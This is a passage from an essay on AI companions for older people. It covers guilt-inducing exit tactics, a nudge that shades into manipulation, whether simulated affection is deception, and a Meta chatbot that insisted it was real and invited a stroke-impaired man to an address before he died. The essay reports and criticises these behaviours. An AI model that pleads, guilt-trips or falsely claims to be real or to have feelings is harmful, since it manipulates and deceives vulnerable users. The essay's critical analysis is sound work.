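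Test designers have begun to measure exit tactics as a fault. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI, counts cliffhangers and attempts to make users feel guilty for being away as engagement hooks. *CompanionSafe* (2026), another benchmark, includes conversations in which the user wants to leave. In one published example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite let the user go without pressure. One example doesn't show how often companions behave well, but outsiders could use tests like these to check an app regularly instead of relying on one audit.

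### How far do the findings reach older people?

The average age of participants in the Harvard experiments ranged from 42 to 46. The two samples chosen to represent the US population must have included some people over 65, but the team analysed the tactics and the length of the chat, not age. It did not test ChatGPT, the chatbot people most often use for company, or any product made for older people, such as ElliQ.

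The effect on older users could be larger or smaller than in this experiment. Participants were paid a fixed sum, so as far as they knew they would earn nothing extra by staying with Jessie, and most presumably had something else to do. A widower with an empty evening gives up less by staying and might stay longer. On the other hand, participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, and some may have answered the chatbot's reply because they thought the study expected it. Someone who has decided to go to bed may be less likely to keep talking.

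The finding about politeness is the one most likely to apply to older users. Participants were polite to a chatbot after only fifteen minutes with it, and their politeness did not depend on loneliness, impairment or a bond with it. There is no evidence here that older people are more polite to chatbots than younger people, but someone who talks to a companion every day has far more occasions to be polite than someone in a single experiment. A spoken plea may also be harder to ignore than a written one.

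Leaving is different when the companion is a robot in the living room. Its owner can't log off as she would from an app, because the robot is still there when she comes back and may speak first. The nearest equivalents to a goodbye are telling it to be quiet, as Anthony Niemiec does with his ElliQ, or asking for it to be collected. A robot that acted hurt when silenced, or pleaded on the day its lease ended, would be using the tactics in the audit at a much more consequential moment. Nobody has published a test of what ElliQ does in either case, and the audit doesn't show whether it uses these tactics.

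### Does a companion's feigned distress trigger the urge to give care?

De Freitas has since proposed an explanation of why some people might find it especially hard to leave. His working paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) draws on attachment theory, the branch of psychology that studies bonds such as the one between a child and a parent. According to the theory, people seek comfort from someone they trust when they are distressed, and want to give comfort when someone else seems distressed. Companion apps offer comfort, and De Freitas argues that an app that voices distress when its user leaves also makes the user want to give it. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need them.

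De Freitas suggests that older people may be particularly vulnerable if they have lost the family members or pets they used to look after. A woman who nursed her husband for ten years until he died is used to caring for someone and now has nobody to care for. If a companion tells her that it dreads being alone at night, she can respond by looking after it. De Freitas adds that people may also withdraw from others because they give the machine the care they might have given to a neighbour.

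People respond to machines that seem to need them. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy containing a digital creature that died if neglected. Owners knew it was not alive but tended it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle said at the time that such objects "push on our evolutionary buttons". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites Replika users who describe guilt and shame at abandoning a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. It also reports that some companions respond by saying they are hurt or afraid.

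Chen and Hiniker found the pattern in everyday conversation too. When one man complained to his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped complaining and asked what was worrying it. Another user's companion demanded to know every morning whether she truly loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. Participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions. They were all young and in romantic relationships with the software, so their accounts are evidence that users respond this way, but not that bereavement strengthens the response.

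The experimental evidence gives less support to the hypothesis that most people stay because they feel responsible for the chatbot. Of the five tactics in the Harvard experiment, emotional neglect comes closest to a plea for care, yet it kept people talking for the shortest time. It also provoked open resistance in about a fifth of the conversations that the researchers read. Guilt did not explain why people stayed. A few replies did look like care, and one participant reassured the chatbot, after repeated pleas, that it had been "more than enough".

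De Freitas can answer that the urge to give care depends on a bond, and that nobody forms one in fifteen minutes. This is plausible, and the original paper had already predicted that guilt would play little part in such short chats. The experiment on conversation length does not settle this, because it tested only the curiosity hook, which makes no appeal to care, and compared five-minute chats with fifteen-minute ones. The claim about older people therefore currently rests on theory and analogy, and the working paper has no data on whether widowed or bereaved users stay longer when a companion pleads with them.

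De Freitas makes two testable predictions. First, if researchers strengthen people's attachment to a companion, for instance through repeated and more personal conversations, its pleas should keep them from leaving for longer. Second, feeling responsible for the companion should help explain why some users see less of other people, even after accounting for how much comfort it gives them. Researchers could test both on people of any age. To learn whether loss changes these effects, they would have to compare older people who have recently lost a spouse or a pet with others of the same age who have not. They would also need to avoid sending manipulative pleas to grieving people who had not agreed to receive them.

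## When does a nudge become manipulation?

Jan Worrell, the widow on the Washington coast who cancelled her deposit on assisted living, took time to warm to her ElliQ. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) describes its first days in her living room in 2023. She said not now when it asked whether she wanted to play a game, and declined when it offered a joke. Every few hours it spoke up again with a breathing exercise, an obscure historical fact or an offer to talk, until she agreed to talk. At 85, she tells it about her day when she comes home, and she was heartbroken when a power cut made it slump forward.

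Dor Skuler of Intuition Robotics told investors that ElliQ uses an availability score, an estimate from 0 to 100 of how likely the user is to respond, to choose between speaking and a silent signal. The software then ranks a few dozen health goals, such as rest, hydration and contact with other people, picks one, and selects personal memories to open the conversation. In Skuler's example, ElliQ recalls the stomach ache that kept its user awake while she was worrying about a friend, and suggests coffee or breathing exercises.

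Nobody forced Worrell to do anything, and she says the robot helps her. But software that draws on what a person has confided and estimates when she will respond could be used for selling as well as for care. Whether such prompts are manipulation depends on the definition, which also matters in law because the EU bans some manipulative AI. Philosophers have not settled on one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026).

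### Rival accounts of manipulation

On one influential view, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, contrast it with persuasion, which offers people reasons or incentives they can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. People who are persuaded or coerced know what is happening to them. A manipulator interferes with a person's decision without their noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness. Suppose you love martinis but should not drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of you are tempting you openly, not manipulating you. But if friends who know you worry about your weight secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, they are manipulating you, even though you agree that you should not drink.

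Influence can be manipulative even when people can see it, if its purpose is hidden. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a packet knows roughly why it is there. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, smokers would rightly feel manipulated.

An open guilt trip is the best counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that this is manipulation even if the daughter knows exactly what her father is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that he has coerced her if she cannot resist, and persuaded her with bad reasons if she can. Klenk also objects that if influence stops being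 manipulation whenever the target notices it, the obvious remedy is to make targets more alert. That remedy would do little for a user with dementia.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do to the other person's mind. Ideally, people believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals, as the manipulator sees them. In one example, Hansel sulks so that Gretel will let him choose the restaurant when it is her turn. She already knows what he would like, but the sulking makes his wishes count for more than they should. Someone who describes starving children vividly to give their suffering its proper weight also appeals to emotion, but is not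 manipulating anyone.

The hardest case for Noggle is the advertiser who plays on customers' feelings but honestly believes the pitch. Noggle judges people by their own standards, so on his account this advertiser does not manipulate the customers. He accepts this, and compares the advertiser to someone who preaches that the earth is flat, who is wrong but not lying. By the same reasoning, a companion company would not be manipulating lonely people if its staff believed that more conversation is always good for them. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds the case of a husband, a terrible cook, who tells his wife to eat his food or he will hurt himself. He just wants her to eat, and is not trying to give her a faulty belief or emotion. Noggle has since answered that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, and that acting this way is also a mistake.

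On Klenk's own account, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. A manipulator wants you to do, think or feel something and does not care whether the method shows you any reasons you have for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the older word suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. To judge a meditation app's notifications, one would ask whether the designers would have chosen the same notifications even if these gave users no reason to meditate. Engagement optimisation fits this account closely, because training that rewards replies will favour whatever wording gets them, whether or not it gives the user a reason to reply.

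Klenk's account may be too broad. Parents use whatever works to steer small children, and most sellers care more about closing a sale than about helping buyers see what reasons they have to buy or not. Klenk accepts that much of this counts as manipulation but argues that manipulation is not always wrong. That position is consistent, but it means that calling a prompt manipulative doesn't settle whether a company should stop sending it.

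### The defence of nudging

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "nudge" for an influence that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or changing incentives much. In their best-known example, a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level because people tend to take what is closest, but anyone who wants cake can still have it. Defenders of nudging argue that the manager has to arrange the food somehow, and may as well do it in a way that benefits people.

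One defence of nudges is that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a passenger on his way to a job interview cannot help bumping into people in a crowded subway car, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The defence is weaker still for a companion robot, which can stay silent, whereas a cafeteria must put something at eye level. Defenders of nudging can reply that silence can also do harm, for instance when a user forgets her pills.

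Sunstein accepts that nudges are manipulative when they do not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" hides a value judgement, but they agree that most of the nudges he and Thaler recommend are open and harmless. They worry more about targeting, because software can find each person's weak point and fit the prompt to it, while the cafeteria treats all its customers alike. ElliQ builds its prompts from one person's memories and habits, so the cafeteria is a poor model for it.

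Borenstein and Arkin (2015), in *Robotic Nudges*, ask whether companion robots should also nudge their users to be more ethical. To illustrate how a robot might encourage a sense of social justice, they draw on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. In follow-up work, they consider robots that would foster empathy. They call nudging for the good of society more controversial than nudging for the user's own good. Arkin had earlier worked with Sony for ten years on the robot dog Aibo and the humanoid Qrio. He told Inverse that the aim was to create a companion with which a person could form a strong bond. Such a bond would make a robot's nudges more effective, and probably harder to examine critically.

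Supporters of nudging often ask for transparency, to protect people's freedom to decide. Calboli (2022) argues that scholars have paid too little attention to what transparency requires when a robot does the nudging. A customer can see how a cafeteria has laid out its shelves. To understand a companion's prompt equally well, a user would need to know why it came at that moment and in those words.

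### Five prompts compared

Ruth is a hypothetical 84-year-old widow who lives alone with a companion robot. The table shows which of five prompts the robot might give her would count as manipulation under each account.

| Prompt | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty belief, desire or emotion (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's nine o'clock, time for your heart pill." | No, because she knows what it is for | No, because it is true and relevant | No, if the makers chose it to remind her that the pill is due |
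| "Your daughter would be proud if you walked today." | Only if it conceals something, such as that her daughter never said so | Only if the makers think it untrue or beside the point | Yes, if they chose it only because it produces more walks |
| "Shall we talk?", timed to her loneliest hour | Yes, if the timing exploits her loneliness and she does not know | Only if the makers think her loneliness will distort her judgement | Yes, if they chose the hour only for its response rate |
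| "Please don't go. I'll be all alone." | Only if she believes it | Yes, because the makers know that her guilt would be misplaced | Yes, if they chose it only because it keeps her there |
| "You should buy this armchair," from a companion she trusts | Yes, if a seller paid for the advice and nobody tells her | Only if the makers think the chair is wrong for her | Yes, if they chose it only because it sells chairs |

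On all three accounts, the pill reminder is not manipulation. They nearly agree that the plea not to leave, which resembles the tactics companion apps use when people say goodbye, is manipulation. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation if Ruth believes that the robot will suffer, because they treat deception as a means of manipulation. If she sees through the plea and stays anyway, they would say that she was persuaded by a bad reason rather than manipulated. Some philosophers would call it manipulation in both cases, because they count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation whether or not the person notices it.

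The accounts disagree most sharply about a companion that makes requests at the hour when its user is loneliest. Susser and colleagues discuss a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could help advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt worthless, and they call that practice manipulative "beyond any doubt". Facebook denied offering it. On Noggle's account, however, a maker who sincerely thinks that Ruth needs company at that hour does nothing manipulative. This view has some merit, since a good friend also rings on the anniversary of a husband's death. But the friend could explain the timing without embarrassment. A companion could likewise tell Ruth that it is asking now because evenings seem hard for her, but it could hardly tell her that it is asking now because this is when she finds it hardest to refuse.

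ElliQ's availability score could support either a nudge or manipulation. Using it to wait until the user is free to talk is only tactful. It would become exploitative if the software learned that people respond most when they feel lowest and timed its prompts for those moments. Saslow does not report this, and Skuler says the score determines only whether the robot may speak, while the health goals determine what it speaks about.

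The accounts also require different evidence. A researcher can ask Ruth what she understands about a prompt, but only the company knows what its designers believed or why they chose it. Noggle thought other people's intentions were usually too obscure for blame to be practical. A software company may be easier to judge than a person, because its test results and training rewards can show why a prompt stayed in the product.

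Those records may also show that no employee chose the line. Susser and colleagues think manipulation must be intentional, which seems to excuse a guilt-inducing reply that came from training without anyone intending it. But they also condemn strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, and training a companion by rewarding it whenever a lonely user replies may be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we could also hold the company responsible by calling the software manipulative when its designers took too little care to prevent such influence.

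### Whose goal does the prompt serve?

If Ruth takes a walk because her robot suggested it, everyone may gain. She stays stronger, her daughter worries less, her insurer pays for fewer falls, the state postpones the cost of a nursing home, and the company can show that its product works. Fortune (2022) describes Susan Tholen, a 66-year-old in Florida with a history of depression, who says she is "well aware that isolation is the enemy." Her daughter lives in Maine and worries about her being alone. When Tholen comes home from a walk, her robot, ElliQ, asks whether she met anyone interesting, which fits both women's wish for her to be less isolated.

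Nudging becomes a problem when the company's interests conflict with the user's. An insurer might save money if a companion suggested breathing exercises before a call to the doctor, but some users would then call too late. A firm that profits from use might gain if the companion suggested another game when a user usually rings her sister. Both prompts would sound as friendly as the ones that help her.

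Dreiman argues in *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* that manipulation by care robots is never justified, but defines manipulation as artful or unfair influence that serves the influencer's own purpose. This argument rules out the insurer's prompt and the firm's, but may not cover well-meant manipulation. Most philosophers think that manipulating someone for their own good can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision seems justified on balance, though it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

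Worrell told the women in her yoga class that her goal in life is to stay in her house. A little flattery that gets her out of her recliner would serve that goal, much as the friend's manipulation serves the woman's decision. The robot would do even better to tell her plainly that stronger legs will help her carry groceries up her twelve steps. However, it is unclear how far ElliQ works toward its users' own goals. Skuler has said that the robot's interruptions serve goals the user has set, but Saslow describes a few dozen goals that come with the program, and someone who wants to stay at home may not want a machine to monitor how much water she drinks.

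A nudge for the good of society is harder to justify than one for the person's own good, because it mainly benefits other people. If a state gives a housebound widow a robot to keep her company, it needs a separate reason, and her separate agreement, before using the robot to make her more charitable.

### Does agreeing once cover every later prompt?

People can agree in advance to be pressured. A smoker who asks a friend to nag her about cigarettes can't fairly complain when the friend does. But such an agreement covers only what the person could foresee. If Ruth signs up for pill reminders and conversation, she has not agreed to the software detecting, six months later, that she always answers when it mentions her late husband. The company also can't rely on her agreeing again after those prompts have begun to influence her, since most medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines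 consent.

Skuler told Fortune that ElliQ shares only what its users consent to share. This limits what other people learn, but not how the robot itself may use what a user has confided when it next prompts them. Dorothy Elicati, a New York widow interviewed for the same article, protects herself by telling ElliQ nothing too personal, because she doesn't quite trust a listening device.

Failing memory can undo a user's consent even if the software doesn't change. She may understand in May that her robot times its prompts by her habits, but forget this by November. On Susser and colleagues' account, an influence that was open is then hidden. Asking for consent once, at installation, cannot prevent this, so the companion would have to repeat the explanation, preferably when it prompts her.

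The robot would also have to accept a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists continual nagging among ordinary manipulative tactics, and a robot that makes a new offer every few hours to someone who keeps refusing comes close to that. Worrell's later affection for ElliQ does not settle whether its early persistence was fair, because people often come to like things that others pressed on them.

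### Does dependence on the speaker change the verdict?

In a New York Times article that The Star republished, Elicati said she did nothing but cry for months after her husband of 65 years died. She said of ElliQ, "she makes me feel cared for". Such attachment seems common. According to Skuler, the company analysed more than 100 users' relationships with the robot and found that most confided in it as a close friend, a therapist or a life partner.

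On Klenk's account, this attachment cannot turn an innocent prompt into manipulation, because only the influencer's reasons for choosing the prompt matter. If manipulation includes pressure, however, the attachment makes a large difference. "I'd be disappointed if you skipped your walk" puts little pressure on Ruth when it comes from a fitness app she can delete, but more when it comes from the only voice she hears all day. An early book on informed consent describes a patient who takes a drug because her doctor will be upset if she refuses and she wants to keep on good terms with him. Ruth might give in for the same reason, although the robot has no goodwill to withdraw.

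Her dependence also raises the standard the company must meet. Noggle argues that genuine friendship requires renouncing manipulation, so manipulating a friend breaks an understanding that may not exist between strangers. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan similarly holds that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of a particular relationship. A company that presents its product as a friend encourages users to be less wary than they would be with a salesman. If it then sells them an armchair through that friend, it should meet the standard for a friend's advice.

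### Don't human carers coax and flatter too?

Defenders of companions can point out that human carers do the same things every day. A nurse praises a resident's cardigan on the way to the shower, and a daughter says that the grandchildren will ask whether Grandma ate her lunch. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that such small manipulations ease so much of social life that manipulation is not even typically bad. Skuler thinks of ElliQ as a doting teenage granddaughter, and defenders can fairly ask why a robot should not coax people as a granddaughter may.

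The comparison shows that an emotional prompt is not wrong just because it comes from a machine. A machine may even be safer than a person in some ways, because it lacks some of the self-interested motives a person may have. A tired aide may coax a resident into bed at seven because her own shift is ending, and a nephew may flatter his aunt because he hopes to inherit from her.

But the comparison does not justify flattery that a company has selected for its effect. The nurse chooses her words for one person and can see that person's reaction when they go wrong. A company can test a thousand compliments on its users and keep the ones that produce the most compliance, without asking why they work. People influence one another's feelings all the time, but that does not entitle a company to engineer that influence.

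Coaxing between people also works in both directions. People with little power, such as prisoners or children, often resort to manipulation because they may have no other way to get what they want. A resident who hates the dining room can sulk until an aide brings her a tray, because the aide cares that she is unhappy. If Ruth sulks at her robot, she gets whatever response the software produces, and the people at the company may never know she was upset.

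## Is simulated affection a form of deception?

When an AI companion tells an older person "I missed you", nothing suggests that it did. A granddaughter who says the same may be exaggerating, but she is capable of missing someone. The companion's words may still be harmless, like the verse in a greeting card. They deceive the user if they cause or sustain a false belief, though philosophers dispute whether deception also requires intent.

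### The original charge

In 2002 probably the most advanced robot pet on sale was Aibo, a plastic dog that Sony's promotional material credited with "real emotions and instincts". The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) to the idea of giving such machines to lonely older people as companions. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines*, extended the objection to robots that provide care or conversation. The argument has four steps:

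1. Robots imitate feelings but have none.
2. A robot companion can greatly improve a lonely person's life only if that person mistakes it, consciously or unconsciously, for something that cares.
3. This mistake is bad for the person, even if it makes them happy.
4. It is therefore wrong to make or supply robots with the aim, or the foreseeable result, of causing the mistake.

Sparrow accepts that a robot dog might, as a toy, brighten an ageing relative's day, just as a television or a spinning top might. But if the relative begins to treat it as a real pet, Sparrow argues, the giver has done them a disservice, and a giver who foresaw this has wronged them. Sparrow and Sparrow compare the pleasure a robot gives someone who has no illusions about it to the pleasure of an interesting view from the window, which is welcome but a poor substitute for company.

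One argument for why a pleasant mistake could be bad for someone is that people have a duty to see the world as it is, though Sparrow calls this duty weak and admits that self-deception sometimes does people good. The more important reason is that most of us want to have friends, and merely believing that we have them would not satisfy that wish. Sparrow imagines a family that connects its bedridden grandparents to a virtual reality machine, which convinces them that they are going to balls and skiing downhill. The grandparents would be overjoyed, yet few people would think the family had treated them well. *Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) later made a similar point by distinguishing the objective elements of a person's welfare from their happiness.

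The virtual reality case is more extreme than most uses of a companion, because the grandparents lose touch with the real world altogether. A widow who chats with a robot for half an hour still spends the rest of her day in the real world. The comparison becomes fairer as the companion takes up more of her life.

Sparrow and Sparrow argue that intending to deceive people to make them happy also treats them as objects to be manipulated. Sparrow developed this objection about disrespect further in 2026.

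The claim that the comfort depends on a mistake is the easiest to doubt. Dorothy Elicati, the New York widow who feels cared for by ElliQ but won't confide in it, evidently knows that it is a machine. Sparrow anticipated such cases, and argues that people who love a robot as they would a pet, while admitting that it is a machine, must hold the mistaken belief subconsciously. But he infers that belief from the feeling, so nothing Elicati could say about her beliefs would count against his argument.

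### Can people feel cared for without believing it?

People cry at films without believing that anyone has died. Users of AI companions may likewise be engaging in make-believe, in which case their comfort does not depend on a false belief.

The interface designer Bruce Tognazzini defended a version of this idea in 1993 by comparing designers to stage magicians. A magician plays a character with supernatural powers but does not claim to have them outside the theatre. By the same standard, a designer may create a warm character as long as users know that the computer itself is not warm. Tognazzini thought people who knew this would not feel cheated when they discovered how the machine worked.

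In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2018) argues that even this comparison makes users too passive. Someone who talks to a companion helps to create the relationship, much as an actor helps to create a play, so he calls it a "co-performance". He argues that describing it only as the designer's trick treats the designer's perspective as the only true one. He still thinks companions are open to criticism. He counts the company that wants the user's data among the performers, and a user may know nothing about its role.

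Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) describes a related theory by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who hold that a smile or a sad voice triggers an emotional response directly, before a person forms any belief about what the other party feels. If they are right, Elicati could feel cared for without believing, even subconsciously, that she is. This explains her case more simply than Sparrow's appeal to a subconscious belief, and at least as well.

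Make-believe requires that people know they are taking part and can stop. When a play ends, the audience is reminded that it was a performance. A companion that is always in someone's home and never breaks character gives its user far fewer such reminders, and a user with failing memory may forget entirely that it is performing.

### Does deception require an intention?

Coeckelbergh's essay *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) separates three accusations that critics tend to treat as one: that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. Coeckelbergh answers that robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually want to make interaction easy rather than to mislead people. He adds that nobody objects to showing small children films in which bears talk. He thinks an artificial emotion should be appropriate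 to the situation, whether or not it is authentic.

Critics often accuse roboticists of paternalism for deciding what is good for older people. Coeckelbergh argues that the critics are paternalistic too when they tell an older person who enjoys her robot that her experience is an illusion. He still agrees that using robots to reduce human contact in care is a moral problem, and he advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that provoke the charge of deception.

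Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception can occur without anyone intending it. They start with whoever ends up with the false belief. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks like the inedible monarch, though the butterfly has no intention of deceiving them. Care homes give some residents with dementia ordinary baby dolls, which manufacturers designed for children. Some residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own beds so that it can sleep.

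Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful false beliefs that they should have foreseen, even if they did not intend them. This view suits companions whose training produces lines that no employee wrote. If deception required intent, a company would count as deceiving its users less just because it had automated more of its writing.

They argue that deception is wrong only when it is likely to harm individuals or society. An older person who thinks a robot cares for her may neglect her friends, worry about the robot or confide things she would not want others to know. Her family may visit less because she seems to have company. She may also follow the robot's advice on matters beyond its competence. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) likewise argues for judging robot deception by its effects on the person deceived and urges more attention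 to its long-term consequences.

Researchers can look for harm, which is an advantage of judging by it, but many of these harms remain predictions. Sharkey and Sharkey therefore want manufacturers to prove, as drug companies must, that robots for vulnerable people do no psychological harm. Sparrow and Sparrow would still object that the list of harms leaves out the main one. If a woman wants someone to love her and wrongly believes that her robot does, her wish is unmet even if her health, savings and friendships are intact.

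### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher thinks critics have aimed at the wrong target. He sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about:

| Kind | What the signal misrepresents | Example | Danaher's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state | The world outside the robot | It says that your daughter rang when she did not | As wrong as it would be from a person |
| Superficial state | A feeling or ability that the robot appears to have but lacks | It says that it loves you | Usually not deception at all |
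| Hidden state | An ability or state that the robot has but conceals | It turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording | Betrayal, if it undermines a close relationship with the user |

Danaher's tolerance of simulated feeling rests on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. Because nobody can look inside another mind, his partner can judge whether he loves her only by how he behaves, and he argues that we should judge robots the same way. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, we have good enough reason to treat its care as genuine. Danaher's claim is about evidence, and he does not say that caring is only behaviour. He also sets a high standard for the behaviour. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, and a robot that professes affection but sometimes acts against its user's interests may be a false friend.

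For companions built on language models, however, affectionate words are weak evidence of feeling. These models are trained on text full of people saying that they love and miss one another, so they would produce such sentences with or without feeling, and a new persona can make the same model tender or brisk. A dog's greeting is different because the dog did not learn it by copying written greetings. Danaher can reply that his test covers everything a robot does, not just what it says. But most companions would do badly on that test, since they can do little for their users except talk, and their manner may change overnight with a software update.

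Danaher's account of betrayal is more persuasive. It draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin relations, such as the one between a buyer and a seller, with thick ones, such as friendship. Friends share a history and owe each other loyalty. Betrayal gives someone good reason to reconsider what such a relationship meant, and it typically involves a third party. Suppose a companion hears about a user's fears every evening for a year and secretly passes them to an advertiser. A company that sold the companion as a friend can't defend itself by saying it was only an appliance. Danaher suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals serve. Roxane should have asked the same question in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, where one man courts her with another man's words.

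Danaher believes that critics who call all robot affection fake cannot easily explain why spying by a companion robot is worse than spying by other devices. But a man who courts a widow to take her savings wrongs her more than a stranger who burgled her would, partly because he pretends to love her. One can therefore accept that a companion's hidden purposes betray its user and still regard its claims of love as deceptive.

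### "I'm REAL": the death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retiree in New Jersey. According to Longreads, he declined mentally after a stroke in 2017 and came to rely on Facebook as his main social outlet. He exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot from Facebook's owner, Meta. Reuters published Jeff Horwitz's investigation of the case on 14 August 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*).

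The New Daily's *How a flirty Meta AI chatbot led to grandfather’s death* (2026) quotes a message from the chat transcript in which the bot told him, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" According to the Reuters report republished by RNZ (2025), the bot repeatedly assured him it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave an address. It also asked, "Should I open the door in a hug or a kiss, Bu?!"

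One evening in March 2025 he set out with a suitcase to catch a train to New York. A tracking device he was carrying showed that he travelled about two miles and stopped near a Rutgers University car park shortly after 9:15, according to Horwitz's account, quoted in FlowingData's *Chasing a fictitious chatbot* (2025). He had fallen and injured his head and neck. He was not breathing when the ambulance arrived, and doctors took 15 minutes to restore his pulse. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real.

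The transcript shows that the bot claimed to be real and invited him to visit. He packed a suitcase, which is strong evidence that he believed it, and it is reasonable to infer that he made the journey because of the invitation. The transcript cannot show why he fell. He was hurrying in the dark, and the effects of his stroke may have contributed. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database therefore goes too far when it calls his death a "direct consequence" of the chatbot's outputs (OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025)).

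The deception would have been wrong even if he had reached New York safely. Danaher's theory does not excuse Meta, because the chatbot made a false claim about the outside world when it described an apartment where a woman was waiting to open the door. The make-believe defence also fails, because the chatbot kept denying that it was a character. Even if nobody at Meta meant to fool this particular man, the company could have foreseen that some user would take an invitation literally, because its internal guidelines permitted such behaviour, according to the New Daily. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* quotes his daughter Julie, who could understand a company's wish to grab attention, "but for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane."

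### What older people say about it

Most older people in the largest relevant survey would not want to believe that an artificial companion was human, even if they had dementia. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, analysed answers from 825 American adults aged 25 to 88, of whom 496 were over 64. Respondents saw pictures of ElliQ and a similar robot, imagined having dementia, and said how comfortable they would be with their main carer "letting you believe that an artificial companion is a real human".

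| Answer | Under 65 | 65 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 35.7% | 48.9% | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28.0% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.5% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 11.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Of the respondents, 69.3% were uncomfortable with the deception, including 73% of those aged 65 and over. Women were less comfortable than men, and people who were confident with computers were more comfortable than those who were not. People who reported memory problems were closest to the imagined situation, but their answers did not clearly differ from those of other respondents.

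The respondents were volunteers in a research panel at an Oregon university and answered in June 2020, before today's chatbots existed. The response rate was 45%, and about 95% of respondents were white and 42% had at least a master's degree, so the exact percentages may not hold for older Americans in general. The question was also about mistaking a machine for a human, not about a robot that admits to being a robot and says "I missed you".

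Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that researchers in Singapore had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot with a cartoon avatar that uses colloquial Singaporean phrases. Participants who found it more human-like were less inclined to use it in daily life. Headlines have overstated this result. The researchers compared different people's impressions of the same chatbot, rather than offering a choice between one that posed as human and one that did not. A general dislike of the chatbot could therefore have influenced both how human-like people found it and how willing they were to use it.

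Participants were also more inclined to use Ami Chat if its responses felt genuine and the conversation resembled one with a friend. This finding gives little support to critics of simulated affection. Older people may want a machine's warmth to feel real even if they don't want the machine to pass for a person.

### "I missed you" and "I'm glad you called"

A companion can say "I missed you" without pretending to be human. In an ordinary chat app, though, the sentence is false because the language model does not run between conversations. The software may have recorded the time while the user was out, but the model was not doing anything that could amount to missing her. This is true even if a language model might feel something while it composes a reply. A robot with sensors may have detected that the room was empty, but detecting someone's absence is not the same as missing them.

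A companion's claim that it missed its user can also fail Danaher's test. If it says this as warmly after ten minutes as after ten days, its behaviour does not fit the feeling it claims to have.

Whether the sentence deceives Ruth, the hypothetical widow of the previous section, depends on how she takes it. If she laughs and says "No, you didn't," she has joined in the make-believe and believes nothing false. If she leaves lunch with her sister early so that the robot won't be alone, she has acted on a false belief and lost time with her sister. A company that sends the line to thousands of lonely people can predict that some will be misled in this way, even if it can't say which ones.

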